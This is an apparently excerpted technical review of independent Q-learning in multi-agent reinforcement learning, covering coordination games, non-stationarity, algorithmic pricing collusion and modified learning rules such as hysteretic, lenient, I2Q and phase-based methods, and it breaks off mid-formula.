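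What the agent learns this way depends on those particular partners. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) shows how strong this dependence can be. In one experiment, four agents each picked an action and predicted what the others would pick, and all four shared a reward for correct predictions. They learned by independent proximal policy optimization, each with its own network, and scored between 8.9 and 10. Even agents that received no observations did well, because the group had settled on simple conventions that made everyone predictable. When the researchers replaced two of the four with agents that followed fixed policies, scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8.

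The same researchers then trained agents from scratch with two partners that did not learn. Each partner repeated a cycle of actions, starting each round at a random point, and a single observation did not reveal where it was in the cycle. Agents whose networks had memory learned to predict the partners, agents without memory did worse, and agents without observations failed. A fixed partner thus removes the drift, but the learner also needs a state that captures whatever the partner's next action depends on.

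The problem also disappears if the other agents' actions don't affect the agent's state transitions or rewards. If T(s'|s,aᵢ,a₋ᵢ) and Rᵢ(s,aᵢ,a₋ᵢ) are the same for every a₋ᵢ, both terms can move outside the sums. The remaining weights add up to 1, so the others' policies drop out of the formulas. Two traffic signals at opposite ends of a large city come close to this if each has a local reward based on its own queue, so each can learn with almost no effect on the other.

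A global reward removes this protection. If both traffic signals receive the city's total waiting time as their reward, each one's learning changes the other's expected reward, even if no car ever passes through both intersections. The choice of reward therefore affects how many other agents an agent's local decision process depends on.

### An experiment with growing numbers of agents

*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) tries to measure how the problem grows with the number of agents. The agents moved on a square grid with 8, 16, 24 or 32 cells per side and had to reach a single goal. They occupied between about 3% and 50% of the cells. Yamaguchi left out the most computationally demanding case, which left 19 combinations of grid size and density, with teams of 2 to 288 agents. Each agent lost 0.005 per step and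 received 1 when it reached the goal. Yamaguchi trained every combination for up to 1,500 episodes with each of 50 random seeds.

A test episode counted as a success if all agents reached the goal. The success rate was high only on small grids with few agents. It fell sharply toward zero on every grid as density rose, and at a given density it was lower on larger grids.

Yamaguchi attributes much of this pattern to what the paper calls kernel drift, the change over time in an agent's local transition probabilities. The experiment used the variance of the learning error within an episode as a proxy for drift and did not measure the probabilities themselves. The learning error is the difference between the network's estimate of an action's value and the target for that estimate. Drift can raise this variance, but so can random rewards, exploration and the learning algorithm itself. Yamaguchi's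 agents also have a store of past experience and a separate network that supplies the targets. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which repeats some tabular Q-learning experiments with deep Q-networks, identifies that store and the updates of that network as two sources of non-stationarity that a table does not have.

The proxy also gives conflicting results. According to the main text, stability declines as the grid grows, meaning the variance of the error rises. But the appendix reports larger variance on the two smaller grids and small, often nearly flat variance on the two larger ones, where success was worst. Yamaguchi proposes that the failures in the most crowded conditions instead come from noisy updates to the network after the drift has weakened.

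Success could also fall for simpler reasons. An episode counts as a failure if even one agent does not reach the goal. If every agent reached the goal 99% of the time, independently of the others, a team of 2 would succeed in 98% of episodes, a team of 128 in 28% and a team of 288 in 6%. Larger grids are also harder to explore, but random moves fell from 100% to 1% of all moves over about 230 episodes regardless of grid size. Training episodes could end once the team's total reward reached 0.8 times the number of agents, and a large team can reach that total before all its members reach the goal. If test episodes ended by the same rule, the rule caused some of the failures. A comparison with agents that learn among fixed partners at the same density would help separate these causes from non-stationarity, but the experiment did not include one.

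The agents were also less independent than the paper's description of them as "fully independent" suggests. Each agent acted on its own observation, but they all shared one neural network, trained centrally on experience pooled from every agent, including experience from earlier policies. This changes how each agent's environment shifts during learning, because every update to the network could change all the agents' policies at once, whereas a separate Q-learner changes only its own policy when it updates its table.

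Yamaguchi added an identifier to each agent's observation so that the shared network could treat the agents differently. A further test removed the identifiers, using 25 seeds on the two smaller grids. The variance of the learning error stayed low, success no longer varied with density, and the agents no longer achieved the coordination seen with identifiers on small, sparse grids. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents are necessary for drift, because without identifiers all agents have the same local transition probabilities.

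That conclusion does not follow from the definition of the local decision process. If all agents follow the same policy, their local processes may be identical, but they still change whenever the shared policy changes. In the matching game, if A and B both choose left with probability p, left is worth 10p to each of them. When an update to their shared network lowers p from 0.6 to 0.3, the value of left falls from 6 to 3 for both. The test shows that identifiers affect what a shared network learns, which is plausible because without them the network must give the same action values to any two agents with the same observation.

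## What unmodified independent Q-learners settle on

Independent Q-learners are not guaranteed to converge in general, but in small games with identical rewards they usually do. The joint action they settle on may be much worse than the best one.

The agents can't make that mistake in the matching game, because both ways of matching give a reward of 10. In Claus and Boutilier's 100 trials, the agents settled on each way of matching about half the time. They coordinated because they acted on their Q-values while still learning them, so a slight preference in one agent's choices influenced the other's. If both had kept choosing at random, their preferences would have been unrelated.

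### The penalty game

Claus and Boutilier's penalty game adds a safe option and a costly mistake. Each agent has three actions, and both receive the reward in the table, where k is zero or negative:

| | A chooses a0 | A chooses a1 | A chooses a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B chooses b0 | 10 | 0 | k |
| B chooses b1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B chooses b2 | k | 0 | 10 |

Three joint actions are Nash equilibria. Two of them pay 10, and the one in the middle pays 2.

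Early in training B chooses almost at random, so a0 and a2 are each worth (10 + k)/3 to A on average, while the middle action, a1, is worth 2/3. If k is below −8, a1 looks best. With k = −100, for example, a0 and a2 average −30. B faces the same averages. As both agents shift to their middle actions, each makes that choice even better for the other, and they end up with a reward of 2 instead of 10.

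Claus and Boutilier found that the larger the penalty, the less often the agents reached an outcome worth 10. They plotted this for joint-action learners and reported the same general pattern for independent learners. The decline is gradual because a learner has only a sample of rewards, and a lucky run of early choices can make a0 look good even when k is well below −8.

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, obtained a surprisingly good result in the same game. With k = −100, their independent Q-learners reached an outcome worth 10 in 97% of 500 trials. This depended on how fast the researchers lowered the temperature of the agents' Boltzmann exploration. They compared several schedules over 1,000 trials each. Every trial lasted 3,000 rounds, and these five schedules started from a temperature of 5,000:

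| Temperature as a share of the previous round's | Round in which it falls below 1 | Trials that reached 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81 | 0% |
| 99% | 848 | 61.7% |
| 99.5% | 1,700 | 84% |
| 99.7% | 2,835 | 96.6% |
| 99.8% | Not within the trial | 73.4% |

The fastest schedule ends exploration while the Q-values still reflect a nearly random partner. Slower cooling probably helps because it gives the agents more rounds in which they already tend to repeat an action that earned a reward of 10 but sometimes retry one that brought a penalty. With the slowest schedule, the temperature was still about 12 when the trial ended, so the agents were choosing partly at random. Matignon and colleagues found the best schedule by trial and error, and a designer who picked one without such tests could easily get 0%.

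### The climbing game

In Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, careful cooling helps much less. The last row gives A's average reward for each action when B chooses at random:

| | A chooses a0 | A chooses a1 | A chooses a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B chooses b0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B chooses b1 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| B chooses b2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A's average | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 |

The best joint action requires a0, but A's average reward is far higher for a2. B's averages are −6.3 for b0, −5.7 for b1 and 1.7 for b2, so B favors b2. The agents therefore first settle on a2 and b2, which gives a reward of 5.

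This is not an equilibrium, and the agents left it in two steps. While A kept choosing a2, B found through occasional experiments that b1 earned 6, and switched to it. Against b1, a1 earns 7 and a2 only 6, so A switched to a1. They stayed there because neither agent can improve on 7 by switching alone.

To reach 11, both agents would have to change together. Suppose B chooses b0 with probability p and b1 otherwise. A's three actions then have expected payoffs of 41p − 30, 7 − 37p and 6 − 6p, so a0 is the best choice only if p exceeds 36/47, or about 77%. B tries b0 far less often than that when it explores. For b0 to become B's best choice, A would have to choose a0 about 73% of the time. Matignon and colleagues report that their independent learners reached 11 in 16% of 500 trials with the best cooling schedule they found.

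Claus and Boutilier state a convergence theorem for independent and joint-action learners in repeated games with identical rewards. The theorem holds under the usual Q-learning conditions on learning rates and exploration, provided that the probability of choosing an action without the highest estimated value also falls to zero. The probability that the agents are playing an equilibrium then approaches 1.

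Their argument for it is informal and follows the same logic as the climb from 5 to 7. As exploration declines, the agents become less likely to experiment in the same round. One agent at a time then switches to a better action, until neither can improve by switching alone. The theorem does not specify which equilibrium the agents reach. Claus and Boutilier point out that it is also of limited practical use in complicated games, because each switch takes longer than the one before. The agents experiment less, and their smaller learning rates make old estimates harder to correct.

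### Five obstacles to coordination

Matignon and colleagues name five difficulties that can keep independent learners from the best joint action.

The agents may have to choose among equally good equilibria, which the researchers call the Pareto-selection problem. In the penalty game, a0 and a2 are equally good for A, and b0 and b2 are equally good for B, but only two of the four combinations give a reward of 10. An agent can therefore know which of its own actions are best and still pick one that doesn't match the other agent's choice. If k were 10, all four combinations would give the same reward and the problem would disappear.

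Non-stationarity also plays a part, as the climbing game shows: B's switch to b1 changed which action was best for A.

Random rewards make such changes harder to interpret. In one version of the climbing game, a1 and b1 together yield one of two rewards with equal probability, averaging 7. After a low reward, A cannot distinguish chance from a different action by B.

Partners' exploration has a similar effect. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the probability that at least one explores in a given round is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1, this is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten. A learner that reacts too strongly to a partner's experiment can abandon a good action. Suppose the pair in the climbing game has found the outcome worth 11, and B tries b1 once, so A receives −30. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's entry for a0 falls from 11 to 6.9, and A will probably keep choosing it.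 With a rate of 0.9, the entry falls to −25.9. A then gives up a0, which makes b0 a bad choice for B.

Finally, penalties for miscoordination can keep learners away from a good equilibrium. Matignon and colleagues call an equilibrium "shadowed" if one agent departing from it alone can bring a lower reward than any lone departure from some other joint action. The reward can fall to −30 if one agent departs from the outcome worth 11, whereas it never falls below 0 after a lone departure from a2 and b2. While partners are still unpredictable, learners favor the joint action where mistakes do less harm. The equilibrium worth 7 is also shadowed, but the agents can reach it from a2 and b2 by changing one at a time.

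Another of their experiments helps to show which difficulties do the most damage. In a small game with six states, one agent first decides whether the pair takes a safe route, which ends with a reward of 7, or a route with a better possible outcome. On the second route, the agents receive the better reward if they choose the same action and a penalty if they do not. The researchers ran 200 trials of each version, always with the same fixed rate of exploration:

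| Reward on the safe route | Best outcome reached, no penalty | Best outcome reached, penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 7 | 100% | 6% |
| 14 or 0 at random | 100% | 12% |

All four versions have two equally good ways to match, and those in the lower row also have random rewards. Neither feature kept the learners from matching when mistakes carried no penalty. The penalty did, and nearly all the trials that didn't end in a match ended on the safe route.

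Random rewards may do more harm in larger teams. Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to as many as five agents. With fixed rewards, unmodified Q-learners reached the best outcome in every trial. With random rewards, they did so in 100% of trials with two agents, 98% with three, 6% with four and 10% with five. But the random version also raised the average reward for the second-best outcome. That reward was always 2 in the fixed version and either 12 or 6 in the random one, for an average of 9, close to the 10 for the best outcome.

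### Results on larger tasks

Independent Q-learning has done better than more elaborate methods in some comparisons and worse in others. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) found in a very large set of experiments that single-agent Q-learning outperformed many algorithms designed for several agents.

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, had found the opposite in two grid games for two players, where agents were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path with Nash Q-learning than with single-agent Q-learning. Both agents did better even if only one of them used Nash Q-learning. The method stores values for joint actions and assumes in each update that the agents will play a Nash equilibrium of the current values. Multiple equilibria could keep it from converging too. It always converged in the game with one equilibrium set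 of Q-values but sometimes failed to in the game with three.

How well independent Q-learners do depends largely on how closely the agents have to work together. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* tested tasks that require close cooperation and tasks that don't. In its version of the video game Space Invaders, two players shared a reward for shooting aliens and could move through each other, so each could do well by shooting as many aliens as possible. Independent deep Q-networks scored higher than several methods with central training, but multi-agent proximal policy optimization, which uses a network that receives both agents' observations during training, scored highest. The comparison favors the independent networks somewhat, because the central methods that did worse all used networks with memory, and memory also lowered the scores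 of other methods in this game.

In a second task, three predators had to trap a faster prey. All three received the same reward, but independent predators did not learn to cooperate. The study attributes this to their separate neural networks, since its independent learners shared a network in the other games. Separate networks cannot be the whole explanation, because the predators trained by multi-agent proximal policy optimization also had them and learned to trap the prey. Information about all agents during training probably helped those predators, although another method with such information did only slightly better than the independent learners.

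In a third task, two agents each had to reach a landmark that only the other agent knew, so the main obstacle was missing information. Independent deep Q-networks did worse than the centrally trained methods, but caught up when they were given memory.

The number of agents matters less than how many of them interact. Matignon and colleagues simulated a surface of 270 actuators that push an object toward a goal, where only the 16 actuators under or beside the object had to coordinate at any moment. Each actuator was an independent learner, and all received the same reward, which was 10 when the object arrived and −50 when it touched the east or west edge. After 300 trials, unmodified Q-learners needed about 20 steps to deliver the object, compared with a minimum of three if no actuator misfired. Their policies remained unstable, but they had learned a good part of the task.

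The same researchers found that even two agents could do badly when they depended on each other completely. To catch a prey, one predator had to move onto it while the other stood next to it in support. Both lost 50 if one moved in without support. Unmodified Q-learners made fewer captures than any of the three modified algorithms. They also received the fewest penalties, which suggests they had mostly learned to avoid the risky move, like the agents in the penalty game.

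The opponent's training can matter as well, as it did in the predator-prey chases of Atif and colleagues, which had two agents on each side. The table gives the average number of steps in a chase during the last 10,000 rounds of training:

| Predators | Prey | Equal speeds | Faster predators | Faster prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 24.9 | 17.5 | 22.4 |
| Central | Independent | 54.4 | 30.1 | 61.5 |
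| Independent | Central | 113.2 | 71.4 | 96.4 |
| Central | Central | 48.6 | 40.2 | 42.2 |

Comparing fully independent with fully central training changes both the predators and the prey, so it does not show which method is better for either side. Independent predators were faster than central ones at all three speed settings against independent prey, but slower at all three against centrally trained prey.

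### Pricing algorithms with private rewards

When firms compete on price, each firm's reward is its own profit, which it can compute from its own sales without messages from its rivals or a central unit. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls it algorithmic collusion when independent pricing algorithms learn to keep prices above the competitive level.

*Less than meets the eye* (Lambin, 2024) summarizes an influential 2020 paper by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in which simple learning algorithms trained at the same time consistently arrived at prices above the competitive level. When the researchers disturbed these prices, the algorithms responded in ways that resembled a scheme of rewards and punishments. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms genuinely collude.

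Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe one way high prices can arise without any such scheme. Suppose two firms each charge a high or a low price. Each earns 3 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper firm earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Whatever its rival does, a firm earns 1 more with the low price, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge it.

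Both firms use ε-greedy Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 and, for simplicity, consider only immediate profit. They have been charging the high price for some time. Each has an entry of 3.0 for the high price and 2.9 for the low price, which is this large because earlier experiments took place against an expensive rival. Firm A now tries the low price:

| Round | Price of A | Price of B | Profits of A and B | A's entries afterwards (high, low) | B's entries afterwards (high, low) |
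|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | High | 4 and 0 | 3.00, 3.01 | 2.70, 2.90 |
| 2 | Low | Low | 1 and 1 | 3.00, 2.81 | 2.70, 2.71 |
| 3 | High | Low | 0 and 4 | 2.70, 2.81 | 2.70, 2.84 |
| 4 | Low | Low | 1 and 1 | 2.70, 2.63 | 2.70, 2.66 |
| 5 | High | High | 3 and 3 | 2.73, 2.63 | 2.73, 2.66 |

In the fourth round, each firm's entry for the low price falls below its entry for the high price, so the firms return to the high price together. The high price earns 0 against a rival with a low price, but both tables still hold the same wrong estimate of 2.70 because each firm has tried the high price only once in that situation. The firms use the low price more often during the price war, so they correct its entry faster.

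Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The firms experiment independently, but each firm's profit depends on both prices, so the errors in their estimates become correlated. The high prices last until new experiments with the low price, which earn 4, raise that price's entry enough for one firm to switch again. This can produce a cycle of random length in which both firms charge the high price most of the time, never settle on the Nash equilibrium, and earn more than they would there.

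The coupling depends on the firms correcting some entries faster than others. Suppose that after each round a firm could work out what the other price would have earned, and that it updated both entries at the same rate. The low price always earns exactly 1 more, so the gap D between the entries for the low and high prices would follow

D ← D + α(1 − D)

and approach 1, whatever the rival did. Both firms would learn to charge the low price. Banchio and Mantegazza show more generally that algorithms that update all actions at the same speed learn to avoid any action that is worse than an alternative regardless of what others do. They also show that the operator of a market can remove the coupling by giving the algorithms enough feedback.

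Researchers disagree about whether to call such outcomes collusion. Banchio and Mantegazza use the word but stress that nobody has to intend it. Lambin calls them "seeming collusion" and disputes the claim that punishment sustains the high prices. In a replication of Calvano and colleagues' experiment, Lambin also tested algorithms with no memory of past prices. These algorithms cannot punish a rival for an earlier price cut, but their prices still ended up above the competitive level.

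Lambin's explanation resembles what happens in the climbing game. The algorithms form their first estimates while their rivals are also experimenting, and these estimates persist after experimentation becomes rare. A firm may then never discover that it would gain by undercutting its rival. This would explain why prices settle at a constant high level, as they did in 64% of Calvano and colleagues' simulations, or move in cycles.

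The test without memory shows that prices can rise without punishment. The test alone does not rule out that punishment helps keep prices high when algorithms do remember, though Lambin argues that the apparent punishments are also a by-product of learning. In 2023, Calvano and colleagues replied to a similar criticism from other researchers, attributing the "spurious" collusion in those researchers' work to how the algorithms explored, combined with optimistic starting values.

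Calvano and colleagues proposed that authorities check pricing algorithms for collusion by testing how they respond to disturbances. If Lambin is right, authorities using such tests can mistake a side effect of learning for a threat, and simpler measures against high prices would be more useful.

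## Changes to the learning rule and the guarantees they give

Changing the learning rule can help independent learners coordinate. Some changes make an agent give less weight to low rewards, because a partner's action may have caused them. Others correct for outdated experience, give the agent a stable target to learn from, or hold the other agents' policies fixed while it learns. Several of the strongest guarantees hold only if all agents receive the same reward.

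### Discounting disappointing rewards

In the climbing game, A undervalues a0 because it averages the reward of 11 with the −30 and 0 it receives when B chooses something else. Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000, keeps the best result instead of the average:

Qᵢ(s,aᵢ) ← max{Qᵢ(s,aᵢ), r + γ max Qᵢ(s',a')}

An entry can only rise, so it has to start low. Once the agents have tried every joint action in the climbing game, A's entries for a0, a1 and a2 are 11, 7 and 6, and B's entries for b0, b1 and b2 are 11, 7 and 5. A then chooses a0 and B chooses b0, even if they have tried that pair only once.

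The agents need an extra rule for ties. In the penalty game, two of A's entries and two of B's rise to 10, so the agents could still pick actions that don't match. Each agent therefore also stores its current best action and replaces it only when another action raises the highest value found so far. When a matching pair first earns 10, both agents store their actions from that round, so the stored actions match. Amato explains that with this rule, the agents converge to an optimal joint policy if the environment is deterministic and they all see the full state.

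The distributed rule fails when rewards are random. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, tested a version of the climbing game in which a1 and b1 together yield 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but under the distributed rule A's entry for a1 rises to 14 and stays there, above the 11 for a0. The same happens to B's entry for b1, so the agents settle on a1 and b1, which yield 4 less on average than the best outcome.

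Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, is less extreme. It uses two learning rates, α for good surprises and a smaller β for bad ones. With δ = r + γ max Qᵢ(s',a') − Qᵢ(s,aᵢ), the update is

Qᵢ(s,aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s,aᵢ) + αδ if δ > 0, and Qᵢ(s,aᵢ) + βδ otherwise.

If β equals α, this is ordinary Q-learning, and if β is zero, entries never fall. The choice of β involves a conflict, which the version with one random reward illustrates. The table shows roughly where A's entries settle when the learning rates are small:

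| β as a share of α | a1, if B always chooses b1 | a0, if B chooses at random | a2, if B chooses at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 11 | 6 |
| 10% | 12.7 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 11.7 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 10.8 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| 100% | 7 | −6.3 | 3.7 |

Early in training, when B is unpredictable, a0 looks better than a2 only if β is less than about 14% of α. But A overrates the random reward, valuing it at more than 11, unless β is more than about 27% of α, so no fixed ratio meets both conditions. A designer can instead start with a small β and raise it toward α as the partners become more predictable.

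Lenient learning makes this adjustment separately for each action. Each action has a temperature that falls every time the agent chooses it. The agent always learns from a reward above its current estimate, but ignores most lower rewards while the temperature is high. In the algorithm of Panait and colleagues, the probability of learning from a low reward is 0.01 + 2.5^(−2T), where the temperature T starts at 500 and falls by 0.5% with each use. An agent therefore ignores about 99% of low rewards during the first 1,000 uses of an action, half after about 1,430 uses, and a sixth after 1,700.

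The researchers ran 10 sets of 1,000 trials, with 7,500 rounds per trial. Lenient learners found the best joint action in 99.2% of trials in the original climbing game and 99.9% in the version with one random reward. Unmodified Q-learners had found it in only 16% of Matignon and colleagues' trials of the original game.

In the hardest version, every joint action yields one of two rewards at random, with the same averages as before. Lenient learners succeeded in 93.5% of trials. They typically began by overvaluing their middle actions at 14 and choosing them often. This lowered the temperatures of those actions, so the agents began to learn from the rewards of zero and lowered their estimates of those actions. The agents then tried other actions, for which they were still lenient, and found the best pair. FMQ, an earlier method that favors actions with a high maximum reward, succeeded in about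 40% of trials.

Panait and colleagues chose the settings after preliminary tests on these games, which have no changing state, and did not prove any guarantees. In larger problems, the agent needs a temperature for every state and action. If it relies on its history instead of the state, the number of temperatures grows exponentially with the length of the history.

These optimistic methods are designed for agents with identical rewards and can backfire when rewards differ. Under the distributed rule, each of the two firms in Banchio and Mantegazza's pricing example would value the high price at 3 and the low price at 4, its profit from undercutting the other. Both would charge the low price and earn 1 instead of 3, because a firm earns 4 only if the other charges the high price.

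### Correcting old experience

Deep Q-networks add another problem because they learn from a store of past experience, called a replay buffer, whose older examples date from when the other agents behaved differently. Suppose that B chose left with probability 0.6 in half of A's stored rounds of the matching game, and with its current probability of 0.3 in the other half. From these rounds, A would estimate that left is worth 4.5, although it is worth 3 with B's current policy.

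Some researchers used only short, recent buffers or gave up replay altogether, which makes training less efficient and can make it less stable. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two ways to keep it. The first gives each stored example a weight in the training error:

weight = π₋ᵢ,now(a₋ᵢ|s) / π₋ᵢ,then(a₋ᵢ|s)

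Each stored example's weight is the probability that the other agents would take the stored actions now, divided by the probability that they would take them when the agent stored the example. In the matching game, if B's probability of choosing left has fallen from 0.6 to 0.3, rounds in which B chose left get a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and rounds in which B chose right get 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. The weighted average reward for A's choice of left is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3, which is correct.

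The weights become erratic with many partners because each weight is a product with one factor per partner. Suppose eight partners each go from choosing an action half the time to choosing it 90% of the time. An old example in which they all chose it gets a weight of 1.8⁸, or about 110, while one in which none of them did gets a weight near zero. By a standard estimate, 1,000 old examples are then only about as informative as 19 new ones. Capping the weights makes them less erratic but introduces a bias.

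The method also requires the other agents' action probabilities, which an independent learner doesn't have. Amato therefore classifies it as centralized training. When agents see only part of the state, the correction is no longer exact, because the probability of a stored example also depends on the other agents' histories.

The second method adds a "fingerprint" to each observation, made up of the number of training iterations so far and the current exploration rate. These indicate how old an example is and therefore roughly how the other agents were behaving, so the network can learn different values for different stages of training instead of averaging over them. Agents that follow the same training schedule can compute both numbers themselves. But the fingerprint cannot distinguish between two training runs in which the other agents learned different things by the same iteration.

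Foerster and colleagues tested both methods on combat between small groups of units in the video game StarCraft, where each unit saw only its surroundings. They found that the methods let independent Q-learning use replay, but they did not prove convergence. Their agents received identical rewards, though the methods don't require this because they concern how the partners behaved, not their goals.

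Even when the replay buffer is up to date, agents that draw examples separately learn from different events, so their policies can drift apart. In 2017, Omidshafiei and colleagues addressed this by having agents draw the same past episodes, which they combined with hysteretic updates.

### Learning from ideal transitions

Instead of tracking what its partners do, an agent can learn what would happen if they made the best of whatever it does. This is the idea behind I2Q, which Jiang and Lu, in *I2Q*, introduced in 2022. They define agent i's ideal transition probabilities as

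P(s'|s, aᵢ, π*₋ᵢ(s,aᵢ))

where π*₋ᵢ(s,aᵢ) is the best combination of the others' actions, given that agent i takes aᵢ. The partners' current policies don't appear in this expression, so it stays fixed during training. Jiang and Lu proved that Q-learning on these transitions gives each action the value of the best joint action that includes it.

An agent can't observe the ideal transitions directly, but in a deterministic environment it can infer them. It first learns a value for each pair of a state and a next state:

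Qˢˢ(s,s') = r + γ max Qˢˢ(s',s'')

The maximum runs over all states s'' that can follow s'. The formula contains no actions, so it doesn't matter which agent's actions caused the transition. The agent then takes the highest-valued next state that has followed its own action aᵢ in state s as the ideal result.

For example, suppose a traffic signal can turn the avenue green. If the next signal does the same, the avenue clears, which is worth 8. If not, it fills up, which is worth 2. So far the next signal has turned the avenue green only 10% of the time. Ordinary Q-learning values the green light at 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6, so it selects a safe alternative that is always worth 5. I2Q values the green light at 8. If the next signal also uses I2Q, both turn the avenue green.

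The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- All agents receive the same reward, which depends only on the state and the next state.
- All agents see the full state.
- The environment is deterministic.
- There is only one optimal joint policy. Otherwise the agents could choose actions from different ones.

Jiang and Lu suggest breaking ties by adding a tiny, fixed random reward to each transition. If this added reward never exceeds (1 − γ)ε, the agents lose at most ε in total. But the agents need the same random rewards, so they have to agree on them in advance.

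When transitions are random, I2Q, like distributed Q-learning, can treat a lucky outcome as the result of good coordination. Jiang and Lu proved that the resulting error is at most (1 − p)/(1 − γp) of the full range of possible values, where p is the worst-case probability of the chosen next state. With γ = 0.9, this bound is about 9% of the range when p is 99% and about 53% when p is 90%. The guarantee is therefore useful only in environments that are almost deterministic.

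Experiments support this. In one task, up to five agents moved along a line and earned the most when they all stood at the center. A region of zero reward separated this point from many positions that earned 30% as much. Independent and hysteretic learners ended up with the lesser reward, while I2Q found the center. Jiang and Lu then added random movement to a version with three agents. I2Q always avoided the lesser reward when the noise was at most 30% of an agent's largest step. At 40% and 50% it sometimes failed, but still did much better than independent learning.

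In 100 randomly generated games, I2Q also learned faster when agents took more random actions, while ordinary independent learners did worse because their partners became less predictable. I2Q earned higher rewards than independent learning when different agents controlled the joints of simulated robots. But Jiang and Lu acknowledge that fully decentralized methods may do worse than centrally trained ones on some benchmarks, such as the harder StarCraft maps.

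*Best Possible Q-Learning* (2023) extends the approach to random environments. An entry now rises to the action's best expected value under any behavior of the partners, rather than to the best single result. In the climbing game with one random reward, a1 is worth 7 on average while B keeps choosing b1, and a0 is worth 11 while B keeps choosing b0, so the occasional reward of 14 no longer misleads A.

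To calculate such averages, an agent needs experience with each possible behavior of its partners, but it can't see their actions. The proof assumes that the agent can sample all the transition probabilities that the partners could produce. *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Su and Lu, 2024) explains that the neural-network version keeps only one buffer and relies on the partners' changing policies for variety. *Best Possible Q-Learning* presents the method as the first decentralized algorithm guaranteed to converge to the global optimum in stochastic environments, but researchers who kept policies fixed during learning had proved a similar result two years earlier.

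### Making the other agents hold still

In MA2QL, which Su and colleagues introduced in 2022, agents take turns updating their Q-values. While one agent learns, the others keep their Q-values unchanged, so the learning agent's environment is stationary.

If all agents receive the same reward and each learner finds its best response during its turn, no turn leaves the group worse off, so the agents eventually reach a Nash equilibrium. It may be a poor one, such as the outcome worth 7 in the climbing game. Taking turns also requires a schedule that tells each agent when to learn. The guarantee holds only if an agent collects new experience in every turn. To avoid collecting that much experience, Su and colleagues reuse old data when they train neural networks.

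Arslan and Yüksel divide training into long exploration phases. During a phase, all agents learn at the same time, but each follows a fixed policy apart from occasional random actions. Each agent updates its Q-table in the usual way and changes its policy only at the end of the phase, when it can use the table to identify the best responses to what the others have been doing.

If all agents switched at once, they could cycle through the same policies without settling. In the matching game, suppose A chooses left and B chooses right. Each would do better by switching, but if both switch, they still don't match. Arslan and Yüksel therefore give the agents inertia, meaning an agent that could improve sometimes keeps its old policy. If each agent keeps its policy with probability 0.5, there is a 50% chance that exactly one switches, which produces a match. The chance that they are still mismatched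 after ten phases is about 0.1%.

This method reaches a Nash equilibrium with high probability in weakly acyclic games. In such a game, agents can get from any set of deterministic policies to an equilibrium by switching to best responses one at a time. Because of inertia, there is always some chance that they follow such a path, and over enough phases they almost certainly will. Games in which all agents have the same reward are weakly acyclic, as are some in which their rewards differ. Each agent needs to observe only the full state, its own actions and its own reward.

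In 2023, Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that agents don't have to start and end their phases at the same time, provided that the phases are long enough and do not differ too much in length. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Space Stochastic Games* (2023) extends the approach to continuous states. It also points out that, with methods based on best responses, the agents in some teams find the best joint policy only if they happen to start with it.

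To escape a poor equilibrium, an agent needs a reason to leave a policy that it can't improve alone. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) provides one by having each agent remember how well it did in recent phases. At the end of a phase, the agent adds up its current policy's Q-values over all states. If the total is close to its best recent total, the agent rarely experiments with a random policy. Otherwise, it experiments much more often. In the climbing game, agents that had recently earned 11 would not stay long at an outcome worth 7.

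Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that the agents eventually follow a best joint policy with probability as close to 1 as desired, if the phases are long enough, the agents remember enough of them, and satisfied agents experiment rarely enough. The proof allows random transitions and rewards that differ between agents, but the agents must agree on which joint policies are best. The researchers call such a setting a common interest game.

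The agents could take a very long time to reach the guaranteed result, because in the worst case they have to find the best joint policy by chance. With 10 states and four actions, each agent has 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies. If two dissatisfied agents each pick a random policy half the time, they will need up to about 4.4 trillion phases on average to find one particular combination, and each phase must be long enough for Q-learning to give accurate values. Learning from best responses may shorten the search, but the theorem doesn't depend on it.

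Every agent must also see the full state. Yongacoglu and colleagues describe how this could work for a surface that moves an object with small air jets. An overhead camera tracks the object and gives its position to all the jets' control units. The learning is still decentralized, although every unit relies on the same camera for its measurements.

### Learning at two speeds

Agents don't have to freeze their policies completely if some of what they learn changes much more slowly than the rest. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent learning in stochastic games*, describe such a method for two players with directly opposed rewards, as in competitive Pong. Each player keeps a value qᵢ(s,a) for each of its actions and a separate value vᵢ(s) for each state:

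qᵢ(s,a) ← qᵢ(s,a) + (α/πᵢ(a|s)) [r + γvᵢ(s') − qᵢ(s,a)]

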